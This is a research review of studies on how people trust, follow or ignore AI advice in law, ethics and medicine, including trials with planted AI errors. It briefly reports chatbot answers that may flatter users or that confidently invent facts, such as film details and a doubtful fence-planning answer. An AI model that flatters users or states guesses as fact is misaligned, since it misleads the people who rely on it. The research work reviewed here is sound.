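*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in the UK. ChatGPT-4o and three specialist lawyers answered 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts to an online legal forum. Fifty participants who didn't know the sources rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. They gave the AI's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74, a moderate effect (d = 0.55, the average gap divided by how much the gap varied from person to person). When 78 new participants repeated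 the task, the gap was smaller, at 7.08 to 6.82 (d = 0.37).

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct. In one of their examples, a homeowner writes that the council has refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insists on plain timber. ChatGPT recommended complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the house is listed or stands in a conservation area or national park. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice could give up a fence she was entitled to build.

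Readers may have taken complicated language for expertise. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average, compared with 170) but scored as harder to read. Lawyers also tend to set out both sides of a question, partly because a client can sue them for bad advice, while LLMs often sound certain. A reader who wants to know what to do next may find a confident answer easier to act on, even if one that gives both sides describes the law better.

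The results for ethical advice are similar. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate and asked it to respond to the same dilemmas. In a pilot study, people who saw both answers without being told who wrote them chose the AI's as more useful 57% of the time. A small panel of scholars and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, though they made too few choices to rule out chance.

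### When the advice carries a label

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), the best-known test of labels, reports two studies with 2,280 people in total. Everyone read the same medical advice, but some were told it came from a physician, others from an AI, and others from a physician working with an AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a physician.

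Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found that the penalty was still there in July 2025, when people had more experience with LLMs than in 2024. They showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for health advice from a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. In two of the conversations, one about diet and cholesterol and the other about chest pain, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. Describing the AI as a medical specialist therefore did not raise its rating.

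They also rated the human nurse as more competent than the AI nurse, with an average of 5.6 out of 7 against 4.8 (d = 0.58). But they rated all three sources above the middle of the scale, so people who prefer a nurse may still think an AI is good enough to ask.

Participants' ratings depended on what the advice recommended as well as who gave it. Some participants read expected advice, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read surprising but accurate advice, such as treating acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. On a four-point scale of whether the patient should follow the advice, participants rated it about 0.15 points lower if it came from an AI and 0.28 points lower if it was surprising. Both reductions show under-reliance, since the advice was sound, but participants also gave the nurse's advice lower ratings when it was surprising.

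Landrum and colleagues also asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Those who agreed more thought the AI nurse was more competent. The researchers suggest that AI may redistribute trust in health advice instead of simply lowering it, and that people who avoid doctors might listen to an AI. But the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation, and participants who agreed more did not rate ChatGPT as more competent.

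Labels don't always lower the AI's score. In Schneiders and colleagues' study, another 50 participants knew who had written each piece of legal advice. They rated the AI's advice 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, a difference that could be due to chance. The lawyers' rating was about half a point higher than in the group that didn't know the sources, and the AI's was no lower. People may feel that they ought to trust a lawyer, as Schneiders and colleagues suggest, and so rate the same advice higher when they know a lawyer wrote it.

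Shekar and colleagues likewise found that labels made little difference to how people judged medical answers, except that people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The study divided only 100 people among three labels, so it could have missed a penalty as small as the one Landrum and colleagues found.

Meincke and colleagues' main experiment helps explain why people can prefer human advisers and still like AI advice. The researchers randomly assigned 658 people to three groups and analysed the answers of 642.

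- People in one group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas.
- Another group read both pieces of advice with the sources named and chose the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time.
- The remaining group read the same advice without the sources and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

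Naming the sources therefore lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points among people who could read its advice. Reading the advice seems to have had a much larger effect, raising the AI's share by 19 points. But Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups also answered different questions. People who hadn't seen any advice said whom they would want to hear from, while the others judged which text was more useful. Someone can find ChatGPT's advice about an unfaithful husband more useful and still want to talk to a person.

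In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading the advice. These were less emotional problems, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, and Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

In everyday life, AI probably has an advantage because people can get its advice sooner. A patient has to choose a doctor, book an appointment and wait before hearing any advice, so her general preference for humans has to be strong enough to justify the trouble. She can read a chatbot's answer within seconds, usually without a doctor's answer to compare it with. An experiment that asks people to choose an adviser before seeing any advice may therefore overstate how much their dislike of AI affects their behaviour.

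### What people do with a chatbot

People can trust doctors more than chatbots and still ask the chatbot first. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) surveyed 546 adults in China that January, all of whom had recently used AI to interpret symptoms and had also seen a health professional. Respondents rated their trust in physicians as a source of health information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 3.66 for AI chatbots and 3.26 for search engines. Yet 55% chose one of the top two of five categories for how often they used AI for self-diagnosis.

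Ding and Wang's interviews with 48 other users suggest why. People turned to AI when symptoms were worrying but mild, or came on at night. Some couldn't get time off work, and others wanted to avoid long waits, high costs or an embarrassing conversation. They often used it to decide whether to see a doctor and which hospital department to visit. For many of them, the realistic alternative to the chatbot was a web search or doing nothing, so using it doesn't show they preferred it to a doctor.

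This survey doesn't show how common the habit is, because it included only people who had used AI in this way. But usage of a single website gives some idea of the demand. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* counted 116,890 completed consultations on Symptomate, a free symptom checker, in 28 weeks of 2025. That total includes consultations with both an older questionnaire and a newer version built on an LLM.

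Schneiders and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 45% of laypeople said they would be likely to use an LLM for legal advice in future. The share varied with the type of problem and was 58% for tenancy law but 25% for civil disputes. People who intend to ask an LLM may not act on its answer, and the survey did not measure whether they would.

Even people who are happy to consult an LLM may get less from it than its test scores suggest. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, while a control group used any source they liked.

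When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, people with an LLM did no better than the control group. For comparison, *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review of four studies in which laypeople identified the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time.

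Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed, and they did not always adopt its correct suggestions. Deference alone would not have solved this, because a patient who follows every word of an answer still gets poor advice if she forgot to mention that her headache came on suddenly. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, so the size of the gap in 2026 could be quite different. But a model's score on a complete written case is still a poor estimate of how well a worried person will do with it.

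*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations rather than invented cases like those Bean and colleagues gave their participants. It used AI classifiers to sort 1.5 million exchanges between consumers and Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2025. One category was "authority projection", or treating the AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance. A mild case might include "you're the expert on this", and a moderate one "you know better than me". In severe cases users submitted to the AI completely, and some called it "Master".

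Severe cases were rare, at about one conversation in 3,900 according to The Decoder, a technology news site. This low rate is reassuring about extreme submission but is weak evidence about ordinary deference. Someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous, believes the answer and closes the window would probably count as a mild case or not be counted at all. The classifiers also made errors. Many of the conversations they flagged had the roles reversed, with users ordering Claude to call them "Master".

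Sharma and colleagues also rated how likely each conversation was to distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. About 5% of health and wellness conversations had a moderate or severe potential to do this, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development. Relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate, at about 8%. These ratings are judgments about risk. Anthropic, where two of the four authors work, says that snapshots of conversations can't directly confirm harm.

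In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. That is a reason to be careful with the experiments in which people preferred the AI's advice, because a usefulness rating doesn't show whether people liked an answer because it was clear and correct or because it told them what they hoped to hear.

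### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Most of these studies ask people to rate advice or choose between advisers. When a patient's doctor and chatbot recommend different things, she has to decide which to believe, and she may think differently of the doctor afterwards.

*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Penn State and other universities. They offered 135 US adults an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. Participants could then get a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

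Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when CareBot agreed with it. When CareBot disagreed, they saw the medical question as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. Their uncertainty increased especially strongly if they already believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

However, Dr. Alex was also a chatbot, which the researchers had play a human doctor so that every participant would get a similar consultation. The effects appeared only among people who found it human-like. Patients might also give more credit to a doctor they had known for ten years than to one they had just met. The result doesn't show that AI has special authority, because a human colleague who disagreed might have raised the same doubts. Patients may call a doctor lazy just because they see the doctor consult an AI, which they wouldn't see if they asked the chatbot themselves at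 home.

Ding and Wang's interviewees had faced such disagreements with real doctors. Most were over small matters, such as which medicine to take, and people responded by asking questions or seeing another doctor. One patient with recurrent gum disease had learned from an AI that irrigation might relieve the pain. When the dentist recommended pulling the tooth, the patient asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed.

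In a more serious case, the AI suggested that a patient's radiating pain could be shingles, but the first physician saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. A second physician later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and nobody found anything wrong with the breast. The patient lost trust in the first physician, but took the doubt the AI had raised to another physician rather than relying on the AI to settle it.

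Ding and Wang conclude from cases like these that AI mostly supports medical authority. In their survey, people who said that AI and their physicians tended to agree also trusted physicians more. The survey can't show which came first, since people who already trust doctors may remember more agreement. If patients do trust a doctor more because a chatbot gave the same diagnosis, they are using the chatbot to check the doctor, and their trust could fall just as easily when the two differ.

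To find out whom the public follows, researchers need field data on what people do when their doctor and an AI disagree. For each case they would have to record what the AI and the doctor each recommended and what the patient did next, such as taking the drug, refusing the operation or seeing someone else. They would also need to establish later whose advice was right and whether the patient had followed it. A similar study of legal advice could follow tenants who had asked both a chatbot and a solicitor whether to contest an eviction.

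Parts of such a study already exist. The Symptomate logs include the level of care the system recommended and what users said they intended to do, but not whether they did it. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users in the US to five versions of an AI symptom conversation, so recruiting enough people is feasible.

Doctors' records would miss many of the disagreements. Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees hid their use of AI and presented its suggestions as their own questions, and one feared that the doctor would take AI use as distrust and treat them differently. Researchers would have to ask patients, or get their permission to match chat histories with medical records.

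## Whether people, physicians included, notice when AI is wrong

Asking a chatbot before a doctor does little harm if people notice the answers that are wrong. Researchers test this by planting wrong answers, and how often people notice them depends heavily on the task. In van Maanen and colleagues' study of X-rays, laypeople accepted only 26% of the false verdicts, but the fractures were easy to see. People do much worse when a wrong answer looks plausible or they have nothing to check it against.

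### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people answered 9,593 questions. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

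Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants ignored the window on nearly half of the puzzles.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 had the AI assistant, and they got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Access to the AI therefore raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered accuracy by about 14 when its answer was wrong.

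When people did consult the assistant, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave report that across all three experiments, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers, rejected 19.7% and solved the puzzle, and rejected 7.1% but still got the puzzle wrong.

These rates overstate the damage, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without the AI. The wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, but people consulted the assistant on only 52.8% of them. If the advice had no effect on the other puzzles, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on those where people consulted the assistant (14.3/0.528). So for every 100 wrong answers people saw, they followed about 80, but the AI caused only about 27 additional errors.

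It's also hard to tell how much thought people gave to the advice. Shaw and Nave count every adoption of a wrong answer as cognitive surrender, but some participants may have worked out the wrong answer "10 cents" themselves before they saw the AI give the same answer. The experiment didn't record first answers, so it can't distinguish these participants from those who copied the reply without reading the question.

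More worryingly, people with the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those working alone, even though about half the advice was wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle, and their ratings did not differ significantly between puzzles where the AI was right and those where it was wrong. This suggests that how sure people feel does little to help them decide which answers to check.

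People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more followed more of them. Paying people for correct answers and telling them right away whether each answer was right raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, but they still followed most of it.

A 30-second limit on each puzzle made people less accurate with or without the AI. Participants with the limit followed 72.3% of the AI's wrong answers and 67.4% of its right ones, while those with unlimited time followed 74.6% of the wrong answers and 80.3% of the right ones. The limit seemed to make people worse at telling good advice from bad, but this difference could be due to chance, and even people with unlimited time hardly distinguished between the two.

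These results come from puzzles designed to mislead people, with an assistant rigged to make the mistake they were prone to. An ordinary chatbot would not get half of such familiar puzzles wrong. Someone who has found ChatGPT reliable at arithmetic has a fair reason to accept its answer, and Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best policy. But people could have caught each wrong answer with a little arithmetic, and most of those who consulted the assistant either didn't do it or did it incorrectly.

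### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People can rarely check a chatbot's answer in their heads. When a person has no way to check, declining to answer may be the sensible response. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when an AI offers them an answer.

Their five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so that an LLM would probably make up an answer. The LLM they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

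In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people who could consult it declined 3%.

People with AI were therefore answering far more questions and getting fewer right. In the next experiment, with 812 people, those without AI were right 28% of the time and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100, while those with AI were right 10% of the time and rated it at about 76. Some participants must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right, even if some of those answers would have been lucky guesses.

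Money did not make people much more cautious. Half of the 812 participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything for saying "I don't know", so it made sense to answer only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. Those with AI in this group declined 2% of the questions and were right 17% of the time, so they lost more than 6 cents per question on average.

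Contrary to Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction, AI did not make people respond less to the stakes. In a later experiment, where participants were reminded of the money before every question, the stakes raised the share of questions they declined from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The two increases did not differ significantly. So people with AI could still respond to the risk of being wrong, but they hardly ever declined to begin with.

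In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer automatically, much as people now see AI summaries in search engines. When no money was at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. The effect therefore isn't limited to people who choose to ask the AI.

Being willing to answer isn't a mistake in itself, since an AI's reply is some evidence and most people probably don't know that LLMs are worse at recalling the colour of a costume than the name of a director. Newer models would also have misled them less. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. But people in the experiments rarely treated the AI's answer as a guess, even on a topic where it nearly always was one. That matters outside the laboratory because admitting ignorance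 is often what leads people to look something up or ask an expert.

### Physicians and planted errors

Physicians know much more about medicine than these participants knew about film costumes, so they should be harder to mislead. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80% of the 1,692 US physicians surveyed used AI at work. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, where an error could affect how they treat a patient.

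*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions as well as their usual references.

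Half of the physicians got GPT-4o's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six cases. Bihorac (2026) describes one of these cases in *When you work with intelligent machines*. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system weakens the muscles. The altered suggestion gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that did not appear in the case.

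A careful reader could have caught that error by looking for the test. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the suggestions.

Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the reasoning on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those whose suggestions included planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with unaltered suggestions named the correct disease as their top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

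These averages include the cases without errors, so they understate how much worse physicians did on the flawed ones. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group got the top diagnosis right in only about 60% of the flawed ones. That is a large drop from 90%, but it also means physicians still got most of the flawed cases right. Some of those correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never looked at the AI's suggestion.

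The trial does not show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. It also compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. Physicians in the second group received three errors where the first group received three correct suggestions, so some of the 14-point difference may come from missing that help rather than from being misled.

A 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues avoids this problem because it has an unaided baseline. In it, 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked alone. That system was not an LLM, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole gap in Pakistan to missing help.

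### Whether the machine is to blame

Qazi and colleagues call their result automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who hears from a respected neurologist that a patient has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis may also stop considering myasthenia gravis, and nobody would call that automation bias.

The trial can't settle this because all the errors came from an AI. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need another group of physicians who read identical wrong suggestions but believed a human specialist wrote them. If this group's scores fell as far as the AI group's, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If the AI group did clearly worse, the physicians must have checked the AI's suggestions less carefully than they would have checked a colleague's. A further group with no suggestions would show how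 much of the drop came from being misled.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar experiment from 2021, in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses by a similar amount in both cases. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, although doctors in 2021 did not yet have LLMs that could argue for a diagnosis in fluent prose.

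More recent evidence suggests that doctors still treat AI and human advice similarly. A news report from October 2026, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. These results don't show whether the faculty would have noticed an error.

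If Zwaan and colleagues are right, "automation bias" is the wrong name for what happened in Pakistan, but a hospital would still have to deal with the errors. A physician might consult a specialist about a few patients a week but could ask an LLM about every one. If she accepted advice from both equally readily, the LLM would expose her to more mistakes unless it was wrong much less often.

### Advice during a consultation

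Written cases leave out most of what happens when a doctor talks to a patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses while the doctor and patient talk. One of the three is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. It ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, with access to over 1,000 clinical guidelines.

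Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients in April and May 2025. A computer randomly determined whether an AI assistant's suggestions appeared on the screen. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors could not use any other reference with or without the assistant, so the comparison probably overstates the assistant's benefit.

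The assistant also ran in the background when the doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often a doctor made the same mistake as the AI by coincidence. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when the suggestion was on the screen, and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden.

When doctors were shown a wrong AI suggestion, they made the same mistake 57% of the time. Their answers when the suggestion was hidden indicate that most of those mistakes would probably have happened anyway, because a case that misleads an AI can mislead a doctor too. After adjustment, the difference between shown and hidden suggestions was 17 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8, which is compatible with no over-reliance or a great deal of it.

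When the AI was right, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if the suggestion was visible and 47 of 73 (64%) if it was hidden. Seeing the suggestion raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 16 or 17 when it was wrong. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that doctors could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They probably did better overall because the AI was right more often than not.

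The assistant seemed to help most with difficult cases. Doctors who used it were 44 points more accurate than unassisted doctors in the hardest quarter of cases and 8 points less accurate in the easiest. However, the researchers ranked the cases by how well the unassisted doctors had done on them. A case on which those doctors did badly by chance would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would appear to gain from the AI even if it had no effect. The apparent harm in easy cases could have arisen in the same way.

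The best evidence that doctors do not simply copy an AI comes from a trial with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model, at two hospitals in western China. The trial included 111 specialists and randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff or go without it. Patients who used it talked to it for about three and a half minutes before seeing a specialist. PreA then wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests.

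Tao and colleagues reasoned that if doctors were copying PreA's assessments, their notes on patients who had used PreA would differ from their notes on other patients. A statistical classifier did little better than guessing at telling the two sets of notes apart. The notes also didn't differ significantly in any of the five areas the team examined separately, including diagnosis, tests and treatment. Consultations were nevertheless 28.7% shorter for patients who used PreA alone.

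This suggests that doctors weren't copying PreA's reports wholesale, but they could still have deferred to it in ways their notes don't show. If PreA usually suggested what a specialist would have written anyway, her notes would look the same whether she had thought the case through or simply accepted the report. Doctors' notes agreed with PreA's diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, openly disagreed in fewer than 6%, and left the diagnosis blank in the rest. Disagreement this rare could mean that PreA was very accurate or that doctors seldom questioned it.

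The specialists did pay attention to the suggestions. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. But they spent only about 15 seconds reading each report and then examined the patient themselves, which gave them a chance the physicians in Pakistan didn't have to notice a mistake. Tao and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial can't show how often the specialists noticed mistakes. Tao and colleagues could find out by taking the cases where the report later proved wrong and comparing the specialists' diagnoses with those of doctors who saw similar patients without a report.

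### What experience protects against

The clearest figures on experience come from Dratsch and colleagues, who studied 27 radiologists in 2023. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how likely a finding is to be cancer, and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. In fact there was no AI, and the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

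| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. The veterans' greater ability to work without help showed only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that measured its radiologists' accuracy while the AI was working well might conclude that experience no longer mattered, then find that it did when the AI failed.

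The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate a mammogram correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. As in the Pakistani trial, the study compared bad advice with good advice, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The AI's suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

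Experience may offer less protection when an AI misses something than when it makes a wrong suggestion. A radiologist can compare a wrong suggestion with her own impression, but she has no particular reason to look again at an unmarked scan. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study of ten people who read screening mammograms for Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had ten readers and its scans included unusually many AI errors.

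Neither experiment shows that AI makes breast screening worse. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, also covered by Sánchez, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and raised no more false alarms. Even if radiologists missed some cancers because they relied on the AI, it helped them find more overall.

How much experience helps probably also depends on how easily a doctor can check the advice. Sánchez suggests that AI works better in screening partly because a doctor can look again at a spot the software has marked. Checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one independently, so a busy doctor has more reason to skip the check. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the contrast between the easy fractures in van Maanen and colleagues' study and the plausible wrong diagnoses in Pakistan.

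A physician's experience is also limited to her field. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study were rating mammograms, which they had done for years. An LLM will just as readily answer a radiologist's question about a drug interaction or a rash, but she may be little better able than her patient to check that answer.

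## Whether experts ignore AI when it is right

A doctor can catch many of an AI's mistakes and still do worse than the AI, because she also overrules it when it is right. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor working alone would get 75. Working with the AI, she overrules it on 20 patients. For five of them she corrects a wrong diagnosis, which fixes half of the AI's ten mistakes. For the other 15 she replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. She finishes with 80 correct diagnoses (90 + 5 − 15), which is more than she would get alone but fewer than the 90 she would get by accepting all of the AI's diagnoses.

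The more accurate the AI, the less a doctor can gain by overruling it. If it gets 98 of 100 patients right, she has only two mistakes to correct, and overruling it on the other 98 would nearly always do harm. Trials that plant errors in the AI's advice mostly measure what doctors lose by following bad advice, so other studies are needed to measure what they lose by rejecting good advice.

### Physicians with GPT-4

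*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) followed up a well-known 2024 trial by the same group. In the 2024 trial, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, while the rest had only the references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

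Some physicians may never have got the better answer out of GPT-4, so the gap doesn't show that they saw the right answer and ignored it. They had no training in how to question GPT-4, whereas the researchers gave it each whole case with a carefully developed prompt. The size of the gap is also very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 29 points), partly because the researchers ran GPT-4 only three times on each case.

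In the 2025 study, another 50 physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. They answered two multiple-choice questions, and after each one they read GPT-4's response and could change their answer. They then answered two more and could chat with GPT-4 before giving a final answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

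Much of the improvement was in deciding what to do with the patient. At first, only 12% of physicians chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. So physicians will change a first decision when an AI gives them a better one. The study doesn't show whether they would have rejected a worse one. When Goh and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within a few days instead of the emergency department.

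Physicians also made good use of GPT-4 in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial of treatment decisions that ran from November 2023 to April 2024. The 92 physicians averaged 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, only slightly higher than the physicians who used it.

The scoring may have helped them, because graders gave credit for correct points but took nothing off for wrong ones, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length cut the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. A doctor can also add an AI's suggestions to a treatment plan without dropping any of her own, while accepting its diagnosis may mean giving up hers. This difference can't fully explain why this trial went better than the one in 2024, because the physicians' largest gain, about 12 points, came on the diagnosis questions.

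### Counting the same evidence twice

Even doctors who pay attention to an AI can combine its advice with their own judgment badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. For some of the X-rays, the radiologists also saw the probability of each condition as estimated by CheXpert, an image-reading AI that is not an LLM. The study measured accuracy by agreement with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, since most of the conditions have no definitive test. CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy.

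The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. In a survey afterwards, only 16% called it inaccurate. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, a mistake the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

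For example, suppose half of the patients with a given symptom have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, so the odds of pneumonia are now 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI's estimate is also 80%, because it detected the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 80%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. A doctor who orders another test below 90% and starts treatment above it would then skip a test that the patient needed.

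An equally informative blood test would have justified the jump to 94%, because it would have told her something the X-ray hadn't.

A radiologist can make both mistakes at once. Agarwal and colleagues describe her final judgment with this formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

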